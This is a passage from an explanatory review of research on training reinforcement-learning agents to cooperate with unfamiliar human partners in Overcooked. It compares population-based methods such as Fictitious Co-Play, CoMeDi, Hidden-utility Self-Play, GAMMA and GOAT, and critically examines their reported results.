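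In layouts with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent was the only agent that used them almost equally. Its preference for one pot was 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1, close to the human players' 0.14, and it chose its favourite pot about 55.5% of the time. Using the pots evenly removes a problem seen in 2019, but it doesn't show that the agent was responding to its partner. An agent that picked pots at random or went to whichever pot needed attention would also score close to 0, and neither strategy requires predicting anything about the person.

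One participant's comments are mixed on whether a good partner has to adapt. This person noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck, but also thought it most efficient when a partner chose a role and stuck to it, which left the participant to adapt by taking the other role.

### What the reversal of 2019 shows

In 2019 the agent trained with a human model did best, but in 2021 such an agent did worse than one trained without a human model. The two studies differed in many ways besides the population, as the table shows.

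| | 2019 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Main population | 3 agents that learned together | 96 frozen partners from 32 separate training runs |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |
| Memory | None | Yes |
| What the agent sees | Grids describing the whole kitchen | An image of the 7 × 7 tiles around it |
| Agents | One for each layout | One for all five layouts |
| Recorded human games behind the clones | 12 to 17 per layout | 5 per layout |
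| Study with people | 60 people, one type of agent each | 114 people, every type of agent |

These differences make it unsafe to compare scores across the two studies. They matter less for comparisons within the 2021 study, where every agent had memory and learned with V-MPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Memory alone therefore cannot explain why the Fictitious Co-Play agent beat the self-play agent. But Strouse and colleagues did not train a Fictitious Co-Play agent without memory, so their results don't show whether the agent needed memory to tell its partners apart.

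The 2021 study reproduced much of the 2019 result, with the clone-trained agent again doing better with people than the self-play agent. Carroll and colleagues had also argued that collaboration would require researchers to "explicitly account for human behavior". The 2021 study undermines this claim, at least for Overcooked, by showing that an agent can do well with people without practising with a model of them.

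The agent trained with human clones in the 2021 study had little human data behind it, which weakens the study as evidence that such data are not worth having. Strouse and colleagues report that their clones learned from 12,000 steps per layout, compared with 18,000 in 2019, but their figure counts each player's steps separately, while the 2019 figure counts game steps, in which both players act at once. Counted per player, the 2019 total is about 36,000, so the 2021 study had a third as much data. It also split the recordings between the training clone and the human proxy, leaving each with the equivalent of two and a half games per layout. Strouse and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in how well their clones performed, but a clone's score when it plays with itself does not show how well it covers the range of things people do.

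The 2021 baseline may also have had weaker training. Strouse and colleagues do not describe an initial stage of self-play like the one Carroll and colleagues used in most layouts.

The clone-trained agent also had only one human-like partner to practise with, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent had 96 artificial ones. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two methods' strengths, and cite work in which training with several clones made an agent more robust with other agents. Later evidence supports their suggestion. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), the agent that did best with people was trained using human recordings.

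### Weak partners or unfamiliar conventions?

The cooperator might have gained by learning to do whatever weak partners left undone, or by learning to recognise a partner's conventions and match them. Only the second would involve working out who it is playing with.

The ablation suggests that the full method makes an agent more tolerant of weak partners. An untrained partner contributes almost nothing, so a game with one mostly measures whether the agent can run the kitchen alone, except in Forced Coordination, where that is impossible. The full method's agent managed 8.6 soups with untrained partners, while the agent trained only with finished partners managed 1.0. This suggests that the second agent had never learned the jobs its expert partners always did. If so, it had the same problem as the 2019 agents, which left the work to a competent clone. Or the untrained partners' erratic play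 may have led it into situations it had never seen.

The scores with the 60 self-play agents give a rough idea of how much the benefit of past checkpoints depended on the weakest partners. A third of these agents were untrained, a third half-trained and a third finished. If the untrained ones played like those in the separate test, the full method's agent averaged about 12.5 soups with the other two-thirds, and the finished-only agent about 9.9. On that assumption, training with past checkpoints added around 2.6 soups with partners that had some skill and 7.6 with partners that had none.

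Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained partners together, so their experiment does not show which group helped more. An untrained network is a poor imitation of a person, who will at least know the instructions. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) assumes that people have some basic skill, and instead takes its checkpoints at 35%, 70% and 100% of the best reward. Untrained partners may still be useful in training if they make the cooperator learn the whole task.

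None of the three test groups isolates the effect of conventions, which would require comparing scores with partners that are equally skilled but do things differently. Extra seeds raised the score from 8.4 soups to 10.6, which is the best sign in the 2021 paper that differences between finished agents matter. This evidence is indirect, because each extra seed also added another half-trained partner that might be weak in its own way.

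Later work shows that separate seeds can produce different, equally good conventions, but some seeds will duplicate others. Zhang and colleagues trained partners separately on many kitchens and then put them in the same corner of Coordination Ring, holding an onion. Some tended to set off clockwise and others counterclockwise. Teiletche and colleagues used a simpler game in which two agents have to meet at one of four equally good landmarks. Populations of four self-play agents covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one population all four agents chose the same landmark. The average is close to chance, since four independent random choices would cover 2.7.

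Random variation between training runs does not produce diverse partners if every run tends towards the same behaviour. In a version of Overcooked, Teiletche and colleagues found that their self-play agents mostly carried onions to the pot and rarely fetched plates. Cooperators trained with these agents by Fictitious Co-Play put no onions in the pot when they met new partners. They scored zero with two scripted partners that fetched plates and served soup but never touched an onion, because neither side started cooking. Including past checkpoints did not help, because these were less skilled but still carried onions. Across all four scripted partners, the average reward was 41, compared with 63 for cooperators trained without the checkpoints, but both figures varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

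This population was much weaker than the original. It came from only four seeds, and none of the self-play agents delivered any soup when paired with a copy of itself. Strouse and colleagues' cooperator might well have coped with the same scripted partners. Still, the experiment shows that the method depends on training runs producing partners that do different jobs. Checkpoints vary only in how well a partner does its job, so without such runs the cooperator gets no practice at doing the work that a different partner would leave undone.

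Tolerance and recognition can also overlap, because an agent may recognise that its partner is weak and adjust to it. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in a cooperator trained similarly but also to predict the next state of the game. Its memory contained information about how much training its partner had had. Strouse and colleagues did not examine their cooperator's memory, and its good scores are compatible with a simpler policy that responds to the state of the pots and stays out of its partner's way.

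### The limits of the method

Strouse and colleagues tested only one game, Overcooked, and their method needs a fixed reward that is known in advance. The cooperator learns to deliver soup and does not infer what people want in general. The researchers warn that the method may produce poor partners if the reward is a poor match for the way people approach a task. There is a hint of this even in Overcooked, where one participant, who moved more slowly than the agents, preferred partners that would accept tomatoes and plates handed to them. The reward depends on soups delivered, so a cooperator gains nothing by working the way its partner prefers unless this leads to more deliveries.

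The researchers also had to choose the partners by hand, deciding how many seeds to use and which checkpoints to keep. They point out that this takes time and may build their own biases into the cooperator. The cooperator may never train with a skill level or style of play that they did not think to include.

They also worry that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population. Suppose a game has five separate conventions, each with two equally good options. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and 32 seeds choosing at random would cover about 20 of them. With ten such conventions there are 1,024 combinations, and 32 seeds could cover at most 3%. The cooperator may not need to meet every combination if it can learn to handle each convention separately. Otherwise, adding seeds soon becomes impractical. Strouse and colleagues suggest training partners with an extra objective that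 rewards them for behaving differently from one another.

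## Populations built for diversity

Fictitious Co-Play leaves the differences between its partners to chance, and separate training runs sometimes settle on the same habits. Other methods reward partners for being different. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe the usual recipe, which is to train every partner by self-play but add a bonus for the diversity of the whole set. For partners P₁ to P_K, training maximises

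J(P₁, P₁) + J(P₂, P₂) + … + J(P_K, P_K) + α × D(P₁, …, P_K),

where D measures diversity and α sets how much it counts. The methods differ mainly in D. The choice matters because training will raise D in whatever way is easiest, which may have little to do with the ways people differ.

### Different actions and trajectories

Trajectory Diversity (2021) compares partners by their trajectories, where a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in a game. Each partner makes some trajectories more likely than others, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the resulting probability distributions. This equals the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual ones. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. It is 0 if the outcome is certain and highest if all outcomes are equally likely.

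Suppose two partners differ only in that one always goes clockwise around Coordination Ring and the other always goes counterclockwise. Each has an entropy of 0. Their average is a fifty-fifty chance of either direction, which has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence is therefore 0.69, the most that two partners can reach. The divergence is 0 if both always go clockwise or if both toss a coin.

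Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, measure diversity over single actions instead. Their D is the entropy of the population's average policy, which gives each action the average of the probabilities that the partners give it. In training, each partner plays with a copy of itself and earns a bonus of −α log p for each action it takes, where p is the action's probability under the average policy. The bonus is therefore larger for actions that the population rarely chooses.

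This measure is high when partners act randomly as well as when they disagree. Teiletche and colleagues write it as the sum of the partners' average individual entropy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their policies. Two partners that each toss a coin to choose a direction at the ring therefore score 0.69, the same as a pair in which one always goes clockwise and the other counterclockwise. With the two largest bonuses that Zhao and colleagues tried in Counter Circuit, the average policy of their five partners had an entropy of 1.79, about the maximum for six actions. Five deterministic partners could reach at most ln 5, or 1.61, even if each chose a different action, so some of the entropy must have come from partners acting at random. In four of the five layouts, Zhao and colleagues chose a much smaller bonus, with which the entropy was between 4% lower and 17% higher than with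 no bonus.

Zhao and colleagues also changed how they pick the cooperator's training partners. They keep three checkpoints of each of the five partners and rank all 15 by how the cooperator is currently doing with them, from 1 for the best to 15 for the worst. The chance of picking a checkpoint for the next game is proportional to the cube of its rank, so the hardest gets about 23% of the games and the easiest about one in 14,400.

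This pushes the cooperator to improve its worst result, sometimes lowering its average. For a cooperator that has to step first in the corridor, always keeping right gives the best average, 0.7, but scores 0 with three of the ten partners. Picking a side at random scores 0.5 with every partner, so its average is lower but its worst result is better. Neither policy requires working out who the partner is.

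Zhao and colleagues prove that good worst-case performance carries over to a person who plays much like one of the partners. In every state, the person's probability of taking each action must be within a fraction ε of that partner's. If the cooperator scores at least C with every partner, it will then score more than C(1 − ε)^T with the person in a game of T steps. But their games of Overcooked last 400 steps, so even if ε is 1%, the guaranteed minimum is less than 2% of C, and the case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

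When paired with a human proxy, the maximum-entropy cooperator outscored agents trained by self-play, co-training, Trajectory Diversity and Fictitious Co-Play in all five standard layouts. It scored best when trained with both the entropy bonus and extra practice with hard partners. However, Zhao and colleagues used only ten training runs for Fictitious Co-Play, compared with 32 in the original study.

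They also tested the agents with people on Mechanical Turk. Averaged over the layouts, the maximum-entropy agent scored higher than the agents trained with Trajectory Diversity or Fictitious Co-Play, and about as high with a person as two people score together. The paper shows these results only in a chart, doesn't report the number of participants, and reuses the self-play and co-training scores from the 2019 study. In Coordination Ring, the maximum-entropy agent delivered soup in either direction, depending on where the person stood. It could do that by looking at the kitchen, without remembering anything about the person.

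Whether D compares actions or trajectories may not matter much. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) presents a method that evolves a population of agents alongside a population of partners. The method earned similar rewards with either measure.

### Two routes, one strategy

Both measures can count a different route as a different strategy. In an example from Sarkar and colleagues, two teams of chefs divide the work in the same way but take different routes around the kitchen. Suppose one chef in each team carries onions to the pot and the other serves the soup. If neither carrier's route gets in the server's way, the two carriers can swap teams and both teams will deliver as many soups as before. Yet the teams never produce the same trajectory, so the divergence between them is at its maximum. A cooperator that trains with partners from both teams practises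 only one way of dividing the work.

The same thing happened in a simple game that Sarkar and colleagues built, in which two players repeatedly choose left or right without seeing each other's moves. Many sequences of moves lead to one reward, and players who follow any of them are compatible, but only one sequence leads to the other reward. A method that rewards differences in action probabilities usually found several versions of the first solution and missed the second.

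*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compares cooperators that each trained with 36 partners in Overcooked. Paired with a human proxy in the Counter Circuit layout, the Trajectory Diversity cooperator scored 60 and 54 from the two starting positions. Fictitious Co-Play, which has no diversity bonus, scored 96 and 93, and the maximum-entropy method scored 109 and 111. All three did about equally well in the Asymmetric Advantages layout. Training with partners whose trajectories differed evidently did not help in Counter Circuit, but the scores do not show whether this was because the partners shared the same strategy.

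### Low cross-play and sabotage

Sarkar and colleagues' own method, CoMeDi, tests whether two partners differ by having them play together. A new partner that does well with an existing one adds little to the population, while one that does badly probably has different conventions. CoMeDi therefore trains partners one at a time, and rewards each new one for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier partner it scores highest with.

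This objective has a loophole. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the existing partner delivers 10 soups when paired with a copy of itself, and that the two scores count equally.

| New partner | Soups with its copy | Soups with the existing partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strategy, different route | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Different strategy | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Same strategy plus sabotage | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

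The saboteur wins as long as it can tell its copy from any other partner. Sarkar and colleagues call the signal it uses a handshake. In their example, a chef starts by putting a plate in an odd place, and its copy picks the plate up. If the plate stays there, the chef can tell that it has a different partner and stops cooperating. The handshake takes a little time, but otherwise the chef may play exactly as the existing partner does. A person who does not know about the plate would get no help, and a cooperator that trains with this chef learns a secret signal that no person uses.

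CoMeDi removes the incentive with what Sarkar and colleagues call mixed-play. For the first part of a game, each player's actions come at random either from a game between copies or from a game with the existing partner. At a random moment the existing partner drops out, the new partner plays both roles, and only the reward from then on counts. A plate that nobody picked up may now be the start of a stretch in which cooperation pays, so a partner that responds with sabotage loses reward. The full objective for partner Pₙ is

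J(Pₙ, Pₙ) − α × J(Pₙ, P*) + β × M(Pₙ, P*),

where P* is the most compatible earlier partner and M is the reward from mixed-play.

The researchers tried different values of β in a game where two players move along a line of five spaces, score by landing on the same space, and lose heavily if either steps off the end. With β at 0, a player stepped off in 16% of the games with the existing partner. With β at 0.5, this never happened, and the new partner played perfectly with its copy. With β at 1, the new partner repeated the existing one's moves in 24% of games, so too much mixed-play can bring back the sameness the method is meant to prevent.

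Sarkar and colleagues then tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring. The CoMeDi agent averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for the same method without mixed-play, 2.24 for a method that rewards different action probabilities, and 2.08 for self-play (p < .001 for each comparison). It also outscored an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 (p = .045). The comparison with the agent trained without mixed-play is the most informative, because the two differed only in whether training discouraged their partners from sabotage. The study did not include Fictitious Co-Play or the maximum-entropy method.

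The researchers classified the situations that came up in these games to see which conventions people used. Of the situations that clearly matched one of CoMeDi's eight conventions, about half matched the first, which came from ordinary self-play. Twenty of the 25 people were closest to that convention, three to the eighth and two to the third, but nobody followed one convention throughout. The self-play agent still scored lowest, so learning only the most common convention was not enough. The CoMeDi agent chose its actions based on the current state of the kitchen. It did not use the history of play to adapt to a particular person, which Sarkar and colleagues leave for future work.

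### Partners with preferences of their own

All these methods assume that a partner wants what the game rewards. Hidden-utility Self-Play drops that assumption. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* illustrates the problem with a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where three onions or three tomatoes make a soup but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play population learned to cook onion soup because it was most efficient. When a person began a tomato soup, the cooperator added onions, which made the soup worthless.

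To produce partners with other preferences, the method lists events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and gives each a random weight. The partner's hidden reward is the sum of the weights of the events that occur. A partner with a large negative weight on picking up onions learns to leave them alone. It trains with a teammate that earns the ordinary reward, so the two learn to play together despite having different rewards. The researchers prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward could produce it. The proof does not cover people who adapt during a game, and a random search over a short list of events will find only some of the possible preferences.

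Different weights often produce the same behaviour, so the method counts each event in a partner's games and keeps the partners whose counts differ most. These biased partners make up half of the final population, and partners trained by the maximum-entropy method make up the other half. Without this filter, the population grew from 36 to 54, but the cooperator did worse with a human proxy in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

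Hidden-utility training helped most where the partner's preferences mattered most. In Distant Tomato, with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the Hidden-utility cooperator scored 278, while those trained by Fictitious Co-Play, the maximum-entropy method and Trajectory Diversity scored between 16 and 23. In Coordination Ring, with a human proxy as partner, the Hidden-utility cooperator did no better than the one trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

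The researchers also recruited 60 volunteers and split them into five groups, one per layout. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and they clearly preferred the Hidden-utility agent. When they then played for the highest score, that agent did better than the others in Counter Circuit and about as well in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. In a kitchen with several recipes and three pots, it averaged 383, against 317 for Fictitious Co-Play, 321 for the maximum-entropy method and 324 for Trajectory Diversity. The close scores of the other three suggest that adding variety in actions or trajectories made little difference to scores with people in that kitchen. None of these comparisons is very precise, because each layout had only about a dozen people.

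In Distant Tomato, only the Hidden-utility agent ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already held some, averaging 1.4 times per game. An agent could learn to do this by matching the pot's contents, which both players can see, without predicting anything about its partner. The result therefore does not establish that the agent recognised what the person wanted.

### Partners written as code

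Someone who knows the game still has to supply the list of events. PopGen, the method of Teiletche and colleagues, uses language models for this job. One model reads a description of the game, proposes many ways of playing, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot, selects the best, and writes each as a Python program. A model that can interpret images checks recorded games to see whether the program behaves as described, and another suggests corrections. The cooperator trains with four of these programs and practises more with those that are hard to cooperate with, as in Zhao and colleagues' method.

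Teiletche and colleagues tested cooperators in four games, each with four scripted partners that the language models had never seen. The PopGen cooperator scored highest with 14 of the 16 partners. Both exceptions were in Overcooked, where rewards were averaged over five training runs. The version of Overcooked they used also rewards subtasks and requires a chef to start the pot by hand.

| Scripted partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Maximum entropy | Fictitious Co-Play |
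|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads the pot | 36 | 11 | 17 | 12 |
| Loads and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 113 | 150 |
| Fetches a plate and serves | 53 | 141 | 2 | 0 |
| Waits by the pot and serves | 53 | 112 | 2 | 0 |

Each run's reward with the partner it did worst with averaged 31.2 for PopGen, 11.2 for CoMeDi, 2.3 for the maximum-entropy method and 0 for Fictitious Co-Play. PopGen's average is very uncertain because its standard deviation was 44.6. Unless rewards can be negative, one of the five runs must have supplied more than half of the total. CoMeDi's average was lower but varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

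The PopGen cooperator did change roles between partners. With the partner that loaded and started the pot, it served about eight soups per game and added almost no onions. With the partners that served, it added about five onions and served nothing. But its reward fell from 341 to 36 when the partner loaded the pot without starting it. The cooperator only had to start the pot itself, but it did so less than once per game. It had learned to fill some gaps left by a partner, but not this one. The state of the pot alone might explain the roles it did take.

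Unlike generative models of human play, PopGen needs no recordings of people, but it depends on how well language models can describe how people might play. The programs also don't always behave as described. The checking model accepted only 63% of the recorded Overcooked games. Teiletche and colleagues ran no tests with people and say a human study is still necessary.

### Larger populations

Training more partners is another way to cover more strategies, but it soon takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the compute needed with Scalable Population Training, in which the partners share most of one neural network and each has only a small final part of its own. Because these parts could learn the same policy, an extra term in the objective rewards the partners for choosing different actions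 in the same situation. When the researchers removed this term, the partners soon acted almost identically, and the cooperator did worse with new partners.

Hui and colleagues tested the method on five-player Hanabi. On a server with 128 GB of memory, the ordinary versions of Trajectory Diversity and the maximum-entropy method had room for only one partner, while the shared network could hold eight. To separate the effect of population size from that of memory, they gave all three methods the shared network and varied the number of partners. The table gives the average score with agents trained by ordinary self-play methods.

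| Partners in training | Trajectory Diversity | Maximum entropy | Scalable Population Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

As populations grew, scores rose up to eight partners, or levelled off at five, and then fell for all three methods. Hui and colleagues conclude that each algorithm has its own best population size. Scores may also have fallen because every population trained for the same length of time, so the cooperator got less practice with each partner in a population of 15. The scores also varied a good deal across only four training runs, and no people took part.

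In a similar test in Overcooked, Teiletche and colleagues kept the amount of practice constant by always using eight partners, but varied how many were distinct and filled the remaining places with copies. With one or two distinct behaviours, every cooperator failed almost completely with at least one test partner. The worst-case reward rose from three behaviours onwards, reaching 39 at best, and the average reward improved little after four. A task may therefore need only a few distinct behaviours, though this result comes from one kitchen with four test partners. More variety can also do harm. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that their most behaviourally diverse population led to worse coordination in the same game.

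### How test partners change the ranking

In Teiletche and colleagues' Overcooked tests, CoMeDi beat PopGen by more than two to one with the two partners that serve soup, but PopGen won by an even larger margin with the other two. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, try to make the choice of test partners less arbitrary. They first train up to 194 candidates with random rewards for events, much as Hidden-utility Self-Play does, then discard any that cannot deliver a soup even with a teammate trained for them.

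Wang and colleagues then choose the candidates that call for the most varied responses. Two partners may behave differently but need the same help, and testing with both would count one skill twice. For each candidate, they take the teammate that trained with it, which is an approximate best response, and count the events in that teammate's play. These counts form a vector, and the dot products between the vectors form a matrix of how similar the responses are. They look for the set of 20 or 30 partners whose matrix has the largest determinant. For two vectors of length 1, the determinant is 1 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are identical, so a set with duplicate responses has a determinant of 0. Finally, they add half-trained versions of the chosen partners.

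The benchmark also adjusts for the score achievable with each partner, by dividing the cooperator's score by that of the best response to the same partner. If a cooperator earns 60 with each of two partners, and the best responses to them earn 80 and 200, its results are 0.75 and 0.3. Averaging the raw scores would count the two games as equally successful.

Wang and colleagues checked the benchmark against people by having 145 participants play with seven agents in two layouts. They compared the rankings of five training methods, including Cooperative Open-ended Learning, which keeps adding new agents to its population during training. In the Counter Circuit layout, the ranking depended heavily on which partners the agents were tested with.

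| Training method | People | ZSC-Eval partners | Human proxy | Self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility Self-Play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum entropy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperative Open-ended Learning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The ranking of methods with self-play agents as partners barely matched the ranking with people (a rank correlation of 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement), though both put self-play last. Wang and colleagues found that self-play agents behave alike even when trained from different seeds, and that they resemble the partners in many training populations. A method can therefore do well with them even if it cooperates poorly with other partners.

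The ZSC-Eval partners reproduced the human ranking of the methods exactly in Counter Circuit, but in Coordination Ring they did no better than the human proxy, with a correlation of 0.9 for both. The evidence that they are the better substitute for people therefore comes from the ranking of five methods in one kitchen. They may also favour Hidden-utility Self-Play, whose training partners come from a very similar procedure. That method ranked first in 13 of the benchmark's 27 combinations of layout and population size. People also ranked it first in Counter Circuit, but third in Coordination Ring, behind the maximum-entropy method and Fictitious Co-Play.

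The definition of diversity can also matter much less than having a population at all. In a football game with three attackers, self-play reached 0.20 of the best responses' score. Fictitious Co-Play and the maximum-entropy method both reached 0.78, Hidden-utility Self-Play 0.80 and Trajectory Diversity 0.81, with overlapping margins of error.

In Overcooked, all the methods came closer to the best possible score with moderately skilled test partners than with highly skilled ones, and larger training populations helped less with the highly skilled partners. Wang and colleagues suggest that the populations contained too few experts who played in different ways. Any competent cooperator can do the work that a half-trained partner leaves undone, but an expert with an unfamiliar strategy may need one particular response.

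## Populations built from human play

Even a very diverse population can leave out the ways people actually play. Researchers can address this by building the training partners from models of people. They then try to predict how people will play when they choose the partners, and the finished agent may not have to predict anyone. The human-aware agent of 2019 was an early example, but it trained with only one model cloned from human play.

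### Twenty clones and a set of unit tests

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, give two reasons why one clone is not enough. A clone resembles a person only in situations like those in its training recordings, and its small mistakes lead it into situations less and less like those recordings. People also differ, and training with one clone gives an agent no incentive to learn to play with anyone else.

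The researchers therefore trained agents with 20 clones, picking one at random for each game. No single person had played enough games to train a clone on, so all 20 learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers also tried partners based on a hand-written planner, which lists the jobs to be done, picks one and walks towards it. Its settings control, for example, how often it pauses and whether it steps aside for others. Finally, they tried "diverse starts", beginning each training game from a situation that came up when people played together.

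Knott and colleagues used unit tests to compare the results. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers check that a program gives the right output for one chosen input. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right behaviour is obvious and records how often it succeeds in 50 attempts. Some tests concern the state of the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter. Others concern the partner, who may insist on walking through the spot where the agent is standing. In the "memory" tests, the partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent has to take over the partner's jobs.

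Much of what these tests revealed did not show up in average reward, the usual measure. The best clones averaged 71.8 with 20 test partners, and planners fitted to human games averaged 77.7. But the clones passed only 21% of the tests on the state of the kitchen, while the planners passed 81%. Ordinary games seldom reach such situations, so failing in them barely lowers the average. An agent that normally earns 100 points but earns nothing in one game out of 50 still averages 98, yet with thousands of users it would fail every day.

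Training with 20 clones instead of one improved average reward and results on every type of unit test. Diverse starts also helped agents pass more tests, but left their average reward the same or lower. Training with a population of planners was no better than training with a single planner, and often worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that the planners varied too much for the agent to learn to play with them all. Agents trained with ten clones and ten planners earned more reward than agents trained with 20 clones, but the gain came from one of the four kitchens, and the test partners were the same mixture of clones and planners.

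None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. The researchers also tried games with people, but found the results too noisy to use without a very large sample, so their evidence for using several clones comes from simulated partners.

They gave every trained agent a memory so that it could work out during a game what type of partner it had. But the most capable version of the planner, which remembers only whether it is stuck, scored 75% on the memory tests, more than the trained agents. An agent can therefore pass these tests without identifying its partner, since it can often see which jobs nobody has done.

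### A model that generates partners

Twenty clones trained on the same recordings provide only 20 partners, and they may be much alike. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* replaces the list of partners with a model that can produce any number of them. The method, GAMMA, is built on a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data.

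One network, the encoder, reads a recorded game and summarises a player's style as a list of 16 numbers, z. The other, the decoder, receives z and what the player has seen and done so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

E[Σ log p(aₜ | z, past)] − β × KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term is high when the decoder gives a high probability to the actions the player took. The second, weighted by β, penalises each game whose z strays from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero for each of the 16 numbers. Without the penalty, the encoder could place the games far apart, and a z chosen at random would probably fall in a gap where the decoder had learned nothing. If the penalty is too strong, every game gets nearly the same z and the differences in style disappear.

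After this training, the decoder can generate partners without the encoder. For each practice game, the researchers draw a random z, and the decoder plays as the corresponding partner while the cooperator learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. A z between those of two recorded players should produce a partner with a style between theirs, so the cooperator can train with partners that nobody recorded.

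The recordings can come from people or from simulated agents. To record a simulated population, the researchers had its members play 100,000 games with one another. They had only a few dozen human games per kitchen, so they also combined the two sources. They trained the model on simulated games, encoded the human games, and averaged the human players' z values. They then drew partners from a bell curve centred on that average instead of on zero, and trained the decoder a little further on the human games.

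This makes most of the practice partners resemble people without requiring the model to learn the whole game from a few recordings. But the average z may describe a style that no player uses, for example if half of them go clockwise and half counterclockwise. Small samples also caused problems. In one kitchen, where the researchers retrained on just 11 human games, the cooperator scored 34 with people when they retrained both the encoder and the decoder, and 104 when they retrained only the decoder. They later found that a stronger penalty largely fixed this.

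The cooperator tested with people has a memory but never receives z, so the explicit model of the partner exists only during training. The researchers also tried a version that receives the partner's z, which it would have to estimate from the person's behaviour during a real game. That version learned faster at first but then got worse because it came to rely too closely on the encoder.

### GAMMA with 80 people

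The researchers recruited 80 people on Prolific to play one-minute games with nine agents in random order. They used Counter Circuit and a harder variant, Multi-strategy Counter, in which players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table compares cooperators trained directly with each kind of partner to cooperators trained with a GAMMA model of those partners. For human recordings, "direct" means training with a behaviour-cloned partner.

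| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum entropy and human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

GAMMA raised the score for every simulated population, most of all for Fictitious Co-Play, but it could not produce strategies missing from the population. None of the CoMeDi partners used tomatoes in the harder kitchen, so the model trained on their games never produced a partner that did, and the cooperator still did badly with people.

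The clone-trained agent outscored the Fictitious Co-Play agent in both kitchens, the reverse of the 2021 result. This Fictitious Co-Play population had only 24 partners, a quarter as many as the original, which may explain part of the difference. In the harder kitchen, the clone-trained agent also beat the other two agents that trained directly with simulated partners. People in that kitchen have to settle on a recipe, and even a crude clone contains some information about which one they tend to choose.

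The agent that used both sources did best in both kitchens. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* reports that it beat the most competitive baselines by 60% and 43%, but the scores in the table show smaller leads. The agent scored 20% more than the best agent trained without GAMMA in Counter Circuit and 9% more in Multi-strategy Counter, where the difference was not statistically significant (p = .43).

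Some of the other p-values are implausibly small. In Counter Circuit, the comparison between Fictitious Co-Play with and without GAMMA has p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁹. Given the paper's standard errors, a p-value that small would require around 500 games per agent, but there could be at most 80, because 80 people each played one round with every agent. The analysis probably treated parts of a game as separate observations, in which case the standard errors are also too small. Large gaps, such as 26 against 58, are still convincing, but a gap of a few points may be noise.

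The participants' ratings mostly followed the scores. They rated the agent that used both sources, and the GAMMA version of Fictitious Co-Play, as more adaptive and less frustrating than the corresponding agents without GAMMA. In the harder kitchen, however, they preferred the GAMMA agent trained on human recordings to the clone-trained agent, even though the GAMMA agent scored lower. One participant began leaving onions on the counter to save time, saw the agent do the same, and concluded that "it learned about my behavior". It may have, but it might also have been responding only to the onions on the counter.

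### Searching for partners that expose a weakness

GAMMA picks its partners at random, so the cooperator spends much of its practice with partners it already plays well with. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GOAT, which adds an adversary that learns to find partners the cooperator plays badly with.

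The adversary cannot simply look for the lowest score, because it would then choose partners that do nothing. It looks instead for high regret, which measures how much better the partner could have done with someone else. For a partner P and a cooperator C, Chaudhary and colleagues define it as

regret = J(P, P) − J(P, C),

the score of the partner with a copy of itself minus its score with the cooperator. Suppose, using made-up scores, that the adversary can choose among three partners.

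| Partner | With its copy | With the cooperator | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes onion soup | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Makes tomato soup | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 15 | −15 |

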